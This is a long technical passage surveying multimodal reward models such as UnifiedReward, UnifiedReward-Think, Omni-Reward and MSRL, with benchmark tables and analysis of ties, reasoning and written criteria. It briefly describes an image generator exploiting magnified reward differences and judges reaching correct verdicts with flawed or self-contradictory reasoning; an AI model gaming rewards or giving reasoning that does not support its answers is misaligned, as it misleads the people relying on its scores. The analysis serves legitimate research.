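The separate scales cause little trouble in GRPO as long as all outputs in a group are scored with the same prompt. Scores of 4, 3, 3 and 2 produce the same advantages as the rescaled scores 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The scales matter when a developer wants to use one quality threshold for several tasks or add rewards from different prompts. The developer then has to set the threshold or the weights separately for each prompt.

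GRPO magnifies tiny score differences, which causes problems even when all the scores are on the same scale. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by UnifiedReward's first author, found that pointwise reward models give very similar scores to images in the same group, and that the image generator learns to exploit the magnified differences. Its method replaces the scores with pairwise preferences.

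### Do comparisons beat scores?

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested pairwise and pointwise judging on six general-purpose models that had not been trained as reward models. It used its own benchmark of human-labeled output pairs, with a written criterion for each judgment. In the pointwise version, the output with the higher score counted as the preferred one.

| Model | Pairwise accuracy (%) | Pointwise accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
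|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.6 | 37.6 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.6 | 43.6 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.4 | 49.5 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.2 | 51.0 | 18.2 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 69.6 | 50.1 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.6 | 53.3 | 18.3 |

Showing a model both outputs should help it detect details that differ between them, but the gaps are very large for an effect of this kind, and the larger Qwen model has a slightly wider gap than the smaller one. Tied scores are another possible cause, because a model that gives both outputs a 4 counts as wrong whenever people preferred one of them.

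Gemma's result suggests that ties matter a great deal. The pairwise figures match the average of two accuracies that Jin and colleagues report separately, one excluding human ties and one including them. Random guessing would score 50% on the first and 33% on the second, or about 42% on average. If the pointwise figures are averaged the same way, Gemma's 37.6% is worse than guessing, even though the same model does well when it is given both outputs. The low pointwise result is probably due to many of its scores being tied.

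Ties alone could produce gaps as large as those in the table. Suppose that in either format, a model picks the better output 75% of the time when it has a preference. On 100 pairs where people preferred one output, the pairwise version gets 75 right. If the separate scores tie on 28 pairs, the pointwise version can be right only on the other 72, and it gets 75% of those, or 54. The gap is 21 points, even though the model is equally good at telling the outputs apart in both formats. In this example, tie rates between 24% and 39% would produce the whole range of gaps in the table.

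Such tie rates are plausible on a coarse scale. If a model gave every output a 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability, two outputs would tie a third of the time. A narrow criterion could raise the rate further, because two images may both fully satisfy it and differ only in other ways. The version of the test that keeps ties counts a tied score as correct when people also called the pair a tie, but this recovers only part of the loss.

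Ties could therefore account for most of the gap, but Jin and colleagues don't report how often the scores tied. Measuring accuracy only on pairs with unequal scores would help separate the two explanations. Ties are easier to fix, because using expected scores would break most of them without extra comparisons. For example, a model that gives a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5 has an expected score of 4.4. But a finer score won't help if the model needs to see both outputs to notice the difference.

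The gap may be a different size for UnifiedReward, which was trained on 148,300 pointwise examples. Some of its target scores, such as EvalMuse's averages, are also finer than whole numbers. Pairwise ranking is still the safer way to pick a winner between two outputs, because it works even when both would get the same score.

### Later versions

The backbone has a large effect on UnifiedReward's accuracy. Wang and colleagues also trained it on Qwen2.5-VL, the newer backbone that LLaVA-Critic-R1 uses. At 7 billion parameters, overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 66.1% with LLaVA-OneVision to 77.7% with Qwen2.5-VL, and accuracy on GenAI-Bench's image pairs (ties dropped) rose from 70.9% to 76.0%. Even a 3-billion-parameter Qwen version reached 72.8% on VL-RewardBench. But accuracy on hallucination questions fell from 78.4% to 68.4% with the 7B Qwen backbone. UnifiedReward results are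 therefore hard to interpret without knowing the version and backbone.

Version 1.5 kept the LLaVA-OneVision size of 7 billion parameters and scored only slightly higher than the original on Omni-Reward's benchmark. Jin and colleagues measured 68.8% for version 1.5 and 67.4% for the original, with ties dropped. Version 2.0, released in September 2025 in sizes from 3 to 72 billion parameters, changed the scoring more. According to its Hugging Face model card, it gives generated images and videos separate ratings for alignment (match to the caption), coherence and style, with physics included in the coherence rating. The developers' Hugging Face collection, *UnifiedReward Training Data*, includes a new set of 337,000 rows for these scores.

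Version 2.0 also added pairwise scoring, in which the model receives two outputs together but gives each its own scores. This lets it compare details while still producing numbers, although an image's scores may depend on which image it is paired with.

Averaging the three scores loses the extra information they provide over a single score. ByteDance's *Source code for verl_omni.utils.reward_score.unified_reward* (2026) prompts the model for alignment, coherence and style scores from 1 to 5, averages them and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. An image with 5 for alignment, 4 for coherence and 3 for style gets 0.75, and so does an image with 3, 4 and 5. Training with this reward treats the two images as equal, even though the first matches its caption better and the second has better style. For a video, the code scores individual frames with the image prompt and averages those scores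 too. It could therefore miss jerky motion if each frame looks good, even though version 2.0 can judge videos directly.

The developers have since moved version 2.0 to newer backbones. *CodeGoat24/UnifiedReward-2.0-qwen3vl-8b*, whose listing on the model-hosting service Featherless is dated November 2025, uses Qwen3-VL, the successor to Qwen2.5-VL. Versions based on Qwen3.5 followed in March 2026, including *CodeGoat24/UnifiedReward-2.0-qwen35-9b* (Featherless, 2026) and a 27-billion-parameter model. All of these versions still cover the original four tasks and both formats. According to the developers' model card on Hugging Face, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 version is also the starting point for a version of UnifiedReward-Think, which generates long reasoning before its verdict.

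Other additions have their own weights. UnifiedReward-Edit, from October 2025, judges both edited images and images made from text, and was trained on about 700,000 examples. It can rank two edits, score them side by side, or rate one edit on how well it follows the instruction and on overall quality. *WorldReward*, released on Hugging Face in September 2026, is a 9-billion-parameter reward model for world models that generate scenes from specified camera movements. A developer judging answers, edits and generated worlds would therefore still use several models from this group.

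## Reasoning before the verdict

A generative reward model predicts each word from the words before it, so anything it writes before its verdict can influence the verdict. Suppose a model has to compare two images generated from the prompt "a red apple beside two green pears". If it answers at once, it has to count the fruit in both images before producing its first word, but if it reasons first, it can write that one image has only one pear and use that sentence when it chooses. Researchers call these written steps chain-of-thought reasoning.

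Preference datasets usually record only which output was better, so developers have to get the reasoning from another model or let the reward model learn it by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. LLaVA-Critic-R1 uses reinforcement learning, but only to judge text answers about images. UnifiedReward-Think, Omni-RewardModel-R1 and MSRL also apply it to models that judge generated images and videos.

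### UnifiedReward-Think

Wang, Li and colleagues introduced UnifiedReward-Think in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* and released it in May 2025. They started from UnifiedReward, assuming it could already reason about pictures but had not learned how to set out a judgment.

Training begins with a "cold start" that teaches UnifiedReward the format for its reasoning. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 10,000 pairs of generated images with their captions. GPT-4o scored each image on several dimensions, added up the scores and picked a winner from each pair. The researchers kept the roughly 5,000 analyses whose winner matched the dataset's label and trained UnifiedReward to reproduce them.

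The finished model uses the same layout. When it compared two images for a caption about a boy eating ramen in a restaurant, it gave the first image 9 for matching the caption, 8 for aesthetics and 9 for authenticity. The second got 8, 7 and 7, so the first won by 26 to 22. The scoring dimensions include temporal coherence for videos, and factual correctness and clarity for text answers.

Only half of GPT-4o's analyses passed the check. If the label was the only filter, GPT-4o agreed with it about as often as chance would, and many of the accepted analyses may have reached the right image by luck. This probably did little harm, because the model mostly learns format from the cold start. When Wang and colleagues used examples from the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B instead, the finished reward model's accuracy changed by no more than 1.1 points on any of four tests.

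In the next stage, rejection sampling, the model wrote its own analyses for pairs from all four of UnifiedReward's tasks. The full training pool has about 105,000 pairs, including 30,000 from LLaVA-Critic and 17,000 from ShareGPTVideo. Wang and colleagues kept the analyses that ended in the labeled choice and trained the model on them. The cold start had covered only generated images, but the model could apply the same layout to videos and text answers.

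The pairs that the model got wrong go to the last stage, GRPO. The model writes eight analyses of each pair, and each analysis earns a reward:

Reward = (1 if the output has the required format, otherwise 0) + (1 if the verdict matches the label, otherwise 0)

As with LLaVA-Critic-R1, the model learns nothing from a pair when all its analyses get the same reward. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the easy pairs before running GRPO, which takes a lot of computation. Otherwise, most of that computation would have gone into pairs the model could already judge.

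Training on failures concentrates labeling errors. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the model picks the truly better output 80% of the time. The model then disagrees with the label on 26% of all pairs, including 8% where the label is wrong. Mislabeled pairs would therefore make up 31% of the data in the last stage, compared with 10% of the original data. Wang and colleagues describe no step for removing them.

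### How much the reasoning added

The table gives accuracy after each stage and for three variants. The first column is overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench, and the other columns exclude pairs that people judged to be ties.

| Model | Text answers about images | Generated images (GenAI-Bench) | Generated videos (GenAI-Bench) | Generated videos (VideoGen-RewardBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 67.5 | 70.9 | 77.2 | 79.3 |
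| After the cold start | 66.9 | 68.6 | 75.3 | 76.8 |
| After rejection sampling | 72.1 | 72.0 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| After GRPO (UnifiedReward-Think) | 73.8 | 72.5 | 82.3 | 80.5 |
| UnifiedReward-Think, answering directly | 73.1 | 71.9 | 81.6 | 79.9 |
| Cold start and GRPO, no rejection sampling | 70.4 | 71.6 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| UnifiedReward with GRPO but no reasoning | 69.0 | 71.3 | 78.4 | 79.5 |

UnifiedReward-Think scored 6.3 points higher than UnifiedReward at judging text answers about images and 1.6 points higher at judging generated images. On the two tests of judging generated videos, it scored 5.1 and 1.2 points higher. For text answers about videos, the later MSRL paper reports a rise from 72.6% to 81.0%, though on ShareGPTVideo, a dataset that both models trained on. Wang and colleagues credit GRPO with the largest improvement, but in their results rejection sampling added more than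 GRPO on all four tests.

When the trained model answers directly, without writing any reasoning, its accuracy drops by only 0.6 or 0.7 points on each test and stays above UnifiedReward's. Most of the benefit therefore comes from training with reasoning, and a developer can keep much of it without waiting for the model to write its reasoning out. With or without written reasoning, the model isn't good at recognizing ties, because Wang and colleagues left them out of the training data. With ties counted, its direct answers scored 57.8% on GenAI-Bench's videos, compared with 60.7% for UnifiedReward.

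Some of the gain could come from the extra training. To test this, Wang and colleagues applied GRPO to UnifiedReward without reasoning, which raised accuracy on text answers from 67.5% to 69.0%. They compare this with the full model's 73.8%, but the full model also went through rejection sampling, which trained it on its own successful analyses. The version with only the cold start and GRPO is a closer comparison, and it reached 70.4%. By that comparison, reasoning adds 1.4 points on text answers and between 0.3 and 0.8 on the other tests. The larger gains appear only with rejection sampling.

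The results by category are less reliable than the overall ones. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy on hallucination questions rose from 58.1% to 72.7%, by far the largest change within VL-RewardBench. But Jin and colleagues list UnifiedReward at 78.4% on the same questions, which would turn the gain into a loss. The two sources roughly agree on UnifiedReward's overall accuracy (67.5% and 66.1%).

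Reasoning may help less when the backbone is stronger. Trained on Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead of LLaVA-OneVision, UnifiedReward-Think scored 75.9% on VL-RewardBench and 76.6% on GenAI-Bench's images. The ordinary UnifiedReward scored 77.7% and 76.0% on the same backbone, according to its own paper. The two versions used somewhat different data, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it doesn't show the six-point gain seen on the older backbone.

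### Omni-RewardModel-R1

Jin and colleagues trained Omni-RewardModel-R1 without distilled examples. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and applied GRPO to 10,000 pairs, about 3% of the dataset they had built for *Omni-Reward*. For each pair, the model receives a prompt, two outputs and sometimes a written criterion. It makes six attempts, each time writing an explanation and then a preference, and the reward depends on whether the preference matches the label.

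On Jin and colleagues' own benchmark, training raised the backbone's average accuracy, excluding ties, from 67.4% to 69.7%. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.2% on generated images and from 64.8% to 72.3% on 3D objects, which the training data don't include. It fell from 64.6% to 62.0% on generated videos and from 78.9% to 75.5% on text answers about videos.

Jin and colleagues also trained a discriminative model, Omni-RewardModel-BT, which scores each output without reasoning. On the seven tasks that both models cover, it averages 74.5%, almost five points higher than the reasoning model. But it used a different backbone and about thirty times as many pairs, so the gap doesn't show that reasoning is worse. The reasoning model scored higher on generated images, at 71.2% to 67.1%. Jin and colleagues call their reinforcement learning a preliminary exploration.

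### MSRL: learning to judge from text first

GRPO needs labeled pairs, which are expensive to collect for visual data but plentiful for text. In *MSRL* (multi-stage reinforcement learning), Wang, Huo and colleagues (March 2026) therefore trained a model to judge text before showing it any images or videos. Its backbone is InternVL3.5, an open vision-language model, in sizes from 1 to 14 billion parameters.

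Wang, Huo and colleagues began the text stage with ordinary next-word training on 40,000 examples that include written reasons, so that the model would learn the format. They then trained it with GRPO on 400,000 text-only preference pairs, using the same format and accuracy rewards as UnifiedReward-Think. The pairs came with machine-written reasons, but the team used only the labels. During this stage they froze the image encoder and the layer that connects it to the language model, since these parts can't learn from text.

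The caption stage uses about 20,000 pairs from the four multimodal tasks, with every image or video replaced by a description that GPT-5 wrote. A choice between two generated images becomes a choice between two descriptions, with the original label. The model now has to name the task, such as "image generation", before it reasons, and it earns a small bonus for naming it correctly:

Reward = format (0 or 1) + accuracy (0 or 1) + 0.2 if the task is right

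When the format is correct, a response earns 2.0 for a right verdict with the wrong task name and 1.2 for a wrong verdict with the right task name, so the verdict still matters more than the task name. Once the model names the task correctly in all its attempts, GRPO cancels the task-name bonus by subtracting the group mean.

Training only on captions could make the model forget what it learned from ordinary text, so Wang, Huo and colleagues mixed in one earlier text pair for every five new ones. In a separate test on a captioned version of VL-RewardBench, training without text pairs gave 74.6% accuracy, a 4:1 mixture gave 75.5%, and equal amounts gave 73.8%.

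Cross-modal knowledge distillation then transfers the skill from captions to images. The caption-trained model writes several analyses of an image pair, using the captions. If four out of five prefer image A, the procedure discards the one that prefers B and any that break the format, then keeps the analysis in which the model was most confident. The model then learns to produce both the caption and that analysis from the images themselves, so that it describes what it sees before judging. Because the procedure relies on the majority verdict instead of the dataset's label, the model can pass on its own mistakes when most of its analyses share them.

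The final stage applies GRPO to about 20,000 labeled pairs with their real images and videos.

For comparison, Wang, Huo and colleagues trained an ordinary discriminative model and an ordinary generative model on the same multimodal preference data. The generative baseline outputs only a verdict because the data contain no written reasons. The VL-RewardBench figures are macro averages.

| Test | Discriminative, 4B | Generative, 4B | MSRL, 4B | Discriminative, 8B | Generative, 8B | MSRL, 8B |
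|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 61.2 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 75.9 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 71.2 | 69.3 | 73.9 | 74.9 | 76.2 | 80.5 |
| ShareGPTVideo | 72.2 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 74.5 | 80.6 | 85.5 |
| GenAI-Bench images | 69.0 | 62.3 | 70.4 | 72.3 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| GenAI-Bench videos | 76.4 | 75.9 | 80.6 | 70.3 | 68.3 | 81.4 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 73.2 | 71.6 | 78.5 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 80.1 |

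MSRL beat both baselines on every test. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 9.3 points higher than the generative baseline on VL-RewardBench and 5.5 points higher on GenAI-Bench's images.

Most of the VL-RewardBench gain depends on the text stage. Without it, accuracy falls from 75.9% to 68.8%, 2.2 points above the generative baseline. This version also lacks the 40,000 examples with written reasons, so it started GRPO without having learned the format. Accuracy is 74.3% without the caption pairs and 73.4% without the distillation. Without the final stage on real images and videos, the model still reaches 72.6%, six points above the generative baseline, which was trained on them.

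The gain is also concentrated where knowledge from text should help most. Accuracy on general questions rose from 57.2% to 75.4%, but only to 62.7% without the text stage. On hallucination questions, where the judge must check an answer against the picture, the full method added 3.7 points. The published ablations cover only VL-RewardBench, so they don't show how much the text stage helps with generated images or videos.

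These experiments also don't show that reasoning caused the improvement. MSRL differs from the generative baseline in its written reasoning, use of reinforcement learning, 440,000 extra text examples and captions from GPT-5. Training a discriminative model on the same 400,000 text pairs would help separate the effect of reasoning from that of more data, but Wang, Huo and colleagues don't report doing this.

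### Where reasoning helps and where it doesn't

In MSRL's baselines, models that wrote their verdicts as text did not always beat those that output a number. At 4 billion parameters, the discriminative model, which outputs a number, beat the ordinary generative one on all six tests, with the largest margin, 6.7 points, on GenAI-Bench's images. At 8 billion, the discriminative model still won on GenAI-Bench's images and videos.

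Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Think, then Score* that reasoning can reverse this result for generated videos: their generative models with reasoning predicted preferences more accurately than discriminative ones. But training was unstable. GRPO gives the whole output one reward, so it penalizes a wrong verdict the same way whether the reasoning was bad or the model drew the wrong conclusion from good reasoning. Their model, DeScore, writes its reasoning as text, then passes the input and reasoning to a reward head that produces the score. GRPO trains the reasoning, and the Bradley-Terry loss trains the score. Early in training, they randomly hide the reasoning, which forces the reward head to use the video too.

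How much reasoning helps also depends on the size of the judge. Jin and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to judge with and without a written critique. The critique improved the weaker models but did little for the stronger ones, and sometimes made them slightly worse. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they switched on the built-in thinking of two model families. Models with 8 billion parameters improved on every measure. Among models with about 30 billion, InternVL3.5 showed no significant gain, while Qwen3-VL got better at judging answers to reasoning questions and slightly worse at judging answers to open-ended ones.

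Giving a strong judge model a list of criteria may help more than asking it to reason step by step. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) compares the two on Qwen3-VL judges. Asking for reasoning didn't help consistently, but criteria written for each prompt raised the 30-billion-parameter judge's average from 71.7% to 74.8%.

All these prompting experiments used models with no reward training, so they don't rule out a benefit from training a large judge to reason. MSRL's gains persisted up to 14 billion parameters, and its larger models benefited more from the text stage, but that stage also added a lot of new preference data. The case for written reasoning is therefore strongest for judges with around 8 billion parameters or fewer, which includes most unified reward models.

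### The cost in time

In the UnifiedReward-Think paper, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that long reasoning slows the model down. Even a short rationale roughly triples UnifiedReward's response time, and scoring two images on several dimensions takes a longer one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that small text-only judges used 1.3 to 2.9 times as much computation when thinking as when answering directly, and were more accurate in most categories. The delay can grow more than the computation, because a model reads its prompt in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time.

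When the 8B MSRL model judged each pair sixteen times and took the majority verdict, its accuracy rose from 75.9% to 77.5% on VL-RewardBench and from 80.5% to 81.3% on Multimodal RewardBench. This required generating about sixteen times as much text. The gain may be worthwhile for choosing a final output, but it is hard to justify when a training run needs many thousands of judgments. For such a run, UnifiedReward-Think's direct answers look like the better choice, since they lose less than a point of accuracy.

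Reinforcement learning doesn't always make the reasoning longer. *R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a reasoning judge for text answers about images, and the judge's outputs were about 15% shorter than the base model's.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

The accuracy reward checks only the verdict, and a judge choosing between two outputs can be right by luck. Suppose a judge reasons soundly on 60 of 100 pairs, gets all of those right, and guesses on the other 40. It will be right about 80 times, and about a quarter of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses.

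*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) measures how often text-only judges give a correct verdict with a flawed critique, by comparing their critiques with ones people wrote. The reported probability was 44% for a 7B reasoning reward model and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This mismatch was extremely rare in math problems, which have many possible answers, so bad reasoning seldom leads to the right one. Gemini 2.5 Pro also compared the critiques, so the exact rates depend on its judgment.

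Wang and colleagues argue that UnifiedReward-Think's layout prevents such mismatches. The model has to add up its scores and choose the higher total, so they treat a correct verdict as evidence of correct reasoning. But the addition doesn't ensure that the scores reflect the picture, because a model could settle on a winner early and then fill in numbers to match. In the ramen example, the model marks the second image down on caption match, aesthetics and authenticity for its focus on the boy's face, so three seemingly separate scores rest partly on the same objection.

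In an example from the MSRL paper, the model reaches the correct verdict but contradicts itself in its analysis. It compares two descriptions of a stage performance and prefers the first, which mentions the rhythm of the drumming. The analysis criticizes that description for leaving out the drums, then praises it a few lines later for including them. An accuracy reward would still give this output full credit.

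Zhang, Lu and colleagues often saw their model favor one answer in its reasoning and then choose the other. Training on verdicts alone can make such contradictions more common. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) tracked how often the reasoning and the final answer disagreed in models that answer questions about images rather than judge answers. Under a reward for correct answers alone, the rate rose from 6% to 19% between steps 60 and 140 of training.

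Several groups now reward more than the verdict. For R1-Reward, Zhang, Lu and colleagues used another multimodal model to check whether the reasoning supports the final choice. This catches contradictions, but a consistent analysis based on a false description of the picture could still pass. *MJ1* (2026) addresses the description more directly by making the judge write down what it sees before comparing the outputs, which improved accuracy even without training. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), which studies text-only judges, multiplies the reward for the verdict by a reward for giving the same reasons people gave, so a correct verdict with none of those reasons earns nothing. Using this method for images or videos would require people to write down why they preferred one output, but most of the datasets behind unified reward models record only which one they chose.

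## Omni-Reward and criteria written in plain language

The better of two outputs can depend on what the user wants. Suppose someone asks which techniques a painting uses to convey emotion. One answer describes short, swirling brushstrokes in thick paint and the contrast of blue with yellow. Another calls the painting a restless dream whose sky pulls the viewer in. An art historian who wants technical accuracy should prefer the first answer, while a curator writing for a public exhibition should prefer the second. Jin and colleagues use this pair to illustrate Omni-RewardBench, the benchmark in *Omni-Reward*. Every judgment in the benchmark has a free-form criterion, a sentence in ordinary language that states what to judge by.

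Most preference datasets record only which output was better. A discriminative model trained on them computes each score from the prompt and the output alone, so it ranks the two answers the same way for the historian and the curator. It must therefore get one of their opposing judgments wrong, however well it analyzes paintings. If d is the difference between the scores, the two judgments together give a Bradley-Terry loss of −log σ(d) − log σ(−d), which is lowest when d is zero. More training doesn't help, because it only pushes the model toward scoring the answers equally.

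A generative model can take a criterion as input, because its instructions can contain any text. But if changing the criterion never changes the label in the training data, the model can learn to predict the labels without using the criterion. This may be why several trained judges in *Multi-Crit* were no better at judging one criterion at a time than the models they were trained from.

### Pairs with a criterion

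Jin and colleagues released Omni-Reward in October 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026. Their training set, Omni-RewardData, combines about 248,000 general pairs from existing datasets with about 69,000 pairs that have a written criterion.

| Task | General pairs | Pairs with a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers to text prompts | 50,000 | 24,277 |
| Text answers about images | 133,124 | 28,178 |
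| Generated images | 52,944 | 17,064 |
| Generated videos | 11,795 | 0 |
| Total | 247,863 | 69,519 |

To make a criterion pair, Jin and colleagues took two outputs from an existing dataset and had GPT-4o write an instruction that favours one of them, along with the matching label. For example, if the dataset ranks a detailed answer above a short one, GPT-4o could write that the answer should fit in a text message and label the short answer as better. This reverses the original ranking, so the model has to use the criterion to predict the label.

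How much the model learns from these pairs depends on how often the criterion reverses the original ranking. Jin and colleagues don't report this rate. If 80% of GPT-4o's criteria favoured the output that was already preferred, a model could ignore every criterion and still get 80% of the pairs right.

Three smaller models (GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B) then checked whether each label fit its criterion. Jin and colleagues argue that checking a label is easier than writing a criterion, so these models can catch GPT-4o's mistakes. The check probably also removes some good criteria that are too hard for the smaller models to apply.

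GPT-4o's criteria also differ from real users' because GPT-4o was given both outputs and could base a criterion on a difference between them. Users normally say what they want before seeing any output, and both outputs may satisfy that equally well.

### The criterion as part of the input

Omni-RewardModel-BT is the discriminative model that Jin and colleagues trained on the full dataset. Its backbone is MiniCPM-o-2.6, an open model that accepts text, images, video and audio. They froze the vision and audio encoders and trained the language model and a value head (also called a reward head). The criterion goes into the system message, which comes before the user's prompt and usually contains general instructions.

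The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with the criterion as an extra input:

Loss = −log σ( r(c, x, w) − r(c, x, l) )

Here r is the score, c the criterion, x the prompt, w the preferred output and l the rejected one. The criterion is optional, so the same formula works for general pairs.

Suppose the model scores the brushstroke answer 2.0 and the dream answer 0.5 under the historian's criterion. The difference of 1.5 implies an 82% preference for the brushstrokes and a loss of 0.20. Under the curator's criterion the scores are 0.4 and 1.7, which implies a 79% preference for the dream and a loss of 0.24. If a model isn't given the criterion, its average loss on these two judgments can't be lower than 0.69.

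Scores under different criteria aren't directly comparable, for the same reason that scores for different prompts aren't. An answer that scores 2.0 for technical accuracy and 0.4 for emotional effect isn't necessarily more accurate than it is moving.

A developer who wants both accuracy and emotional effect can still add each answer's two scores and compare the totals, because any constant the model adds for a criterion is the same for every answer to that prompt. But if the accuracy scores vary more than the emotional effect scores, accuracy will have more influence on the ranking. The developer could instead put both qualities in one criterion, but the model would then set their relative weight. Separate criteria also take more computation, since scoring ten images on three criteria requires thirty passes through the model.

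### Omni-RewardBench

Omni-RewardBench has 3,725 items across nine tasks. Each item contains a prompt, two outputs, one criterion and a label, which can be a tie.

| Task | Items | Average criteria per pair of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers to text prompts | 417 | 2.7 |
| Text answers about images | 528 | 2.8 |
| Text answers about videos | 443 | 2.6 |
| Text answers about audio | 357 | 2.8 |
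| Generated images | 509 | 7.6 |
| Generated videos | 529 | 4.4 |
| Generated audio | 411 | 3.0 |
| Generated 3D objects | 302 | 4.2 |
| Edited images | 229 | 2.0 |

Jin and colleagues describe the items as 3,725 preference pairs, but a pair of outputs appears once for each of its criteria. The 509 items for generated images therefore seem to come from about 67 pairs of images. A judge that misreads one image can get a whole group of items wrong, so the results are less precise than they would be with 509 separate pairs.

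Three computer science PhD students who co-wrote the paper also wrote the criteria and labeled the items. Under the guidelines, they had to examine both outputs and then write sentences describing ways to compare them. The team discarded 38% of the samples: 23% because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and 15% because the annotators disagreed about which output was better.

They report agreement of 0.701 on Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the annotators' disagreement with what chance would produce:

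Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The annotators disagreed about 30% as much as they would have if they had labeled at random. Jin and colleagues argue that explicit criteria leave less room for personal or cultural differences, so having only three annotators from similar backgrounds matters less. This is convincing for some criteria, such as whether a small cake in the corner of a photograph stayed the same after an edit, but less so for others, such as whether an owl character's gaze looks wise and mysterious.

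Jin and colleagues compared the rankings of ten models on Omni-RewardBench and VL-RewardBench and found a rank correlation of only 0.46. They attribute the differences in ranking to Omni-RewardBench's extra modalities and its written criteria. But with ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.8.

### How the benchmark handles ties

In the version of the benchmark that keeps ties, a prompted judge can declare a tie, although its instructions discourage this. For a discriminative model, Jin and colleagues count a gap between scores as a tie if it falls below a threshold, as Kirstain and colleagues did. However, Jin and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the best accuracy on the benchmark itself, which can make the model look better than it is.

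For Omni-RewardModel-BT, this advantage is tiny. When two scores are nearly equal but the pair isn't a real tie, the model's choice is probably right about half the time. Calling every close pair a tie therefore gains a point for each real tie and loses a point for about half of the others, so it helps only if more than a third of the close pairs are real ties. The published accuracies imply that about 12% of all items are ties, so ties would have to be almost three times as common among the close pairs as they are overall.

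The results suggest that Omni-RewardModel-BT's scores are almost no help in recognizing ties. If the model never declared a tie, its accuracy with ties included would be about 65.2%, calculated from its results with ties excluded. Jin and colleagues report 65.4% with the best thresholds, so the tie rule also hardly inflates the model's accuracy.

### Does the model follow the criteria?

Jin and colleagues trained the same backbone on the general pairs alone to test whether the criterion pairs matter. The table shows accuracy with ties included, and the overall figures are averages over all nine tasks.

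| Task | All training data | General pairs only | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers to text prompts | 75.3 | 54.9 | −20.4 |
| Text answers about images | 60.2 | 49.8 | −10.4 |
| Text answers about videos | 68.9 | 64.8 | −4.1 |
| Generated images | 58.4 | 59.1 | +0.8 |
| Generated videos | 64.1 | 61.1 | −3.0 |
| Edited images | 59.0 | 53.7 | −5.2 |
| Overall | 65.4 | 58.7 | −6.7 |

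Removing the criterion pairs also shrinks the training set by 22%, and Jin and colleagues didn't replace them with other data. But a lack of data is unlikely to explain the result for text prompts, because the untrained backbone, prompted as a judge, scored 61.4% on that task, more than the model trained on 248,000 general pairs. Training on those pairs seems to have made the model favor one kind of answer, even when the criterion called for something else.

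The criterion pairs helped much less with generation. Without them, accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points on the four tasks with text outputs but only 2.1 points on the five generation tasks. For generated images, the model got four more of the 509 items right without them, a difference well within chance.

One likely reason is that the image criteria often favour the same image. A picture of a witch that people like overall probably also meets two of the benchmark's criteria, that the details are intricate and that the witch stands out from the background. If six of eight criteria favour one image, a judge that ignores them all can still get 75% right. HPSv2, whose training included no written criteria, scored 73.7% on generated images with ties excluded, compared with 67.1% for Omni-RewardModel-BT. On text answers to text prompts, HPSv2 scored 49.2%, about the same as guessing. The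 image part of the benchmark may therefore be a poor test of whether a judge follows criteria.

The training labels may also be worse for images. GPT-4o labeled the criterion pairs, and as a prompted judge on Omni-RewardBench it got 86.9% of the text-prompt items right with ties excluded, but only 69.6% of the generated-image items. The three smaller models may have missed many of its mistakes about images.

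### When the criterion contradicts the judge's preference

A judge's ability to follow criteria matters most when the criterion favours the output the judge would otherwise reject. Jin and colleagues tested this by asking models prompted as judges to choose between outputs, first without a criterion and then with one in the prompt. They split the items by whether the first choice matched the human label under the criterion. On the second choice, accuracy was lower for items where the first choice had conflicted with the label than for items where it had matched, by 26.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

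These gaps are large, but they show that both judges used the criteria. A judge that ignored the criteria would repeat its first choice every time. It would get all the matching items right and all the conflicting ones wrong, which is a gap of 100 points.

Some of the gap may come from harder items. If GPT-4o-mini misreads an image, it can choose the wrong output both with and without the criterion. The item then counts as a conflict, even if the criterion favours the image that most people would prefer anyway.

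A better test would count how often the judge gets both verdicts right when two criteria favour different outputs from the same pair, as Multi-Crit does for text answers about images. Omni-RewardBench could support the same test because it also has pairs with opposing criteria, such as the two answers about the painting. Jin and colleagues give conflict results only for the two prompted judges, both from 2024, so it is unclear how well Omni-RewardModel-BT handles such conflicts.

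### UnifiedReward-Flex: criteria chosen by the judge

Omni-Reward needs someone to write the criterion. This is easy for one comparison but harder for a training run with thousands of different prompts, where a single criterion may not suit them all. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) introduced UnifiedReward-Flex, a model that chooses its own criteria for each comparison. The model, released in February 2026, judges generated images and videos but not text answers.

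The model always starts from three broad dimensions. For images, these are how well the image matches the prompt, its visual quality and its aesthetics. Within each dimension, the model chooses narrower criteria to suit the prompt and the outputs, and it can add another dimension if needed. For a picture of a child healing a wounded kirin, a mythical creature, it added "Narrative & Interaction" to judge whether the two figures appear to be in the same story. The model then picks a winner in each dimension, followed by an overall winner.

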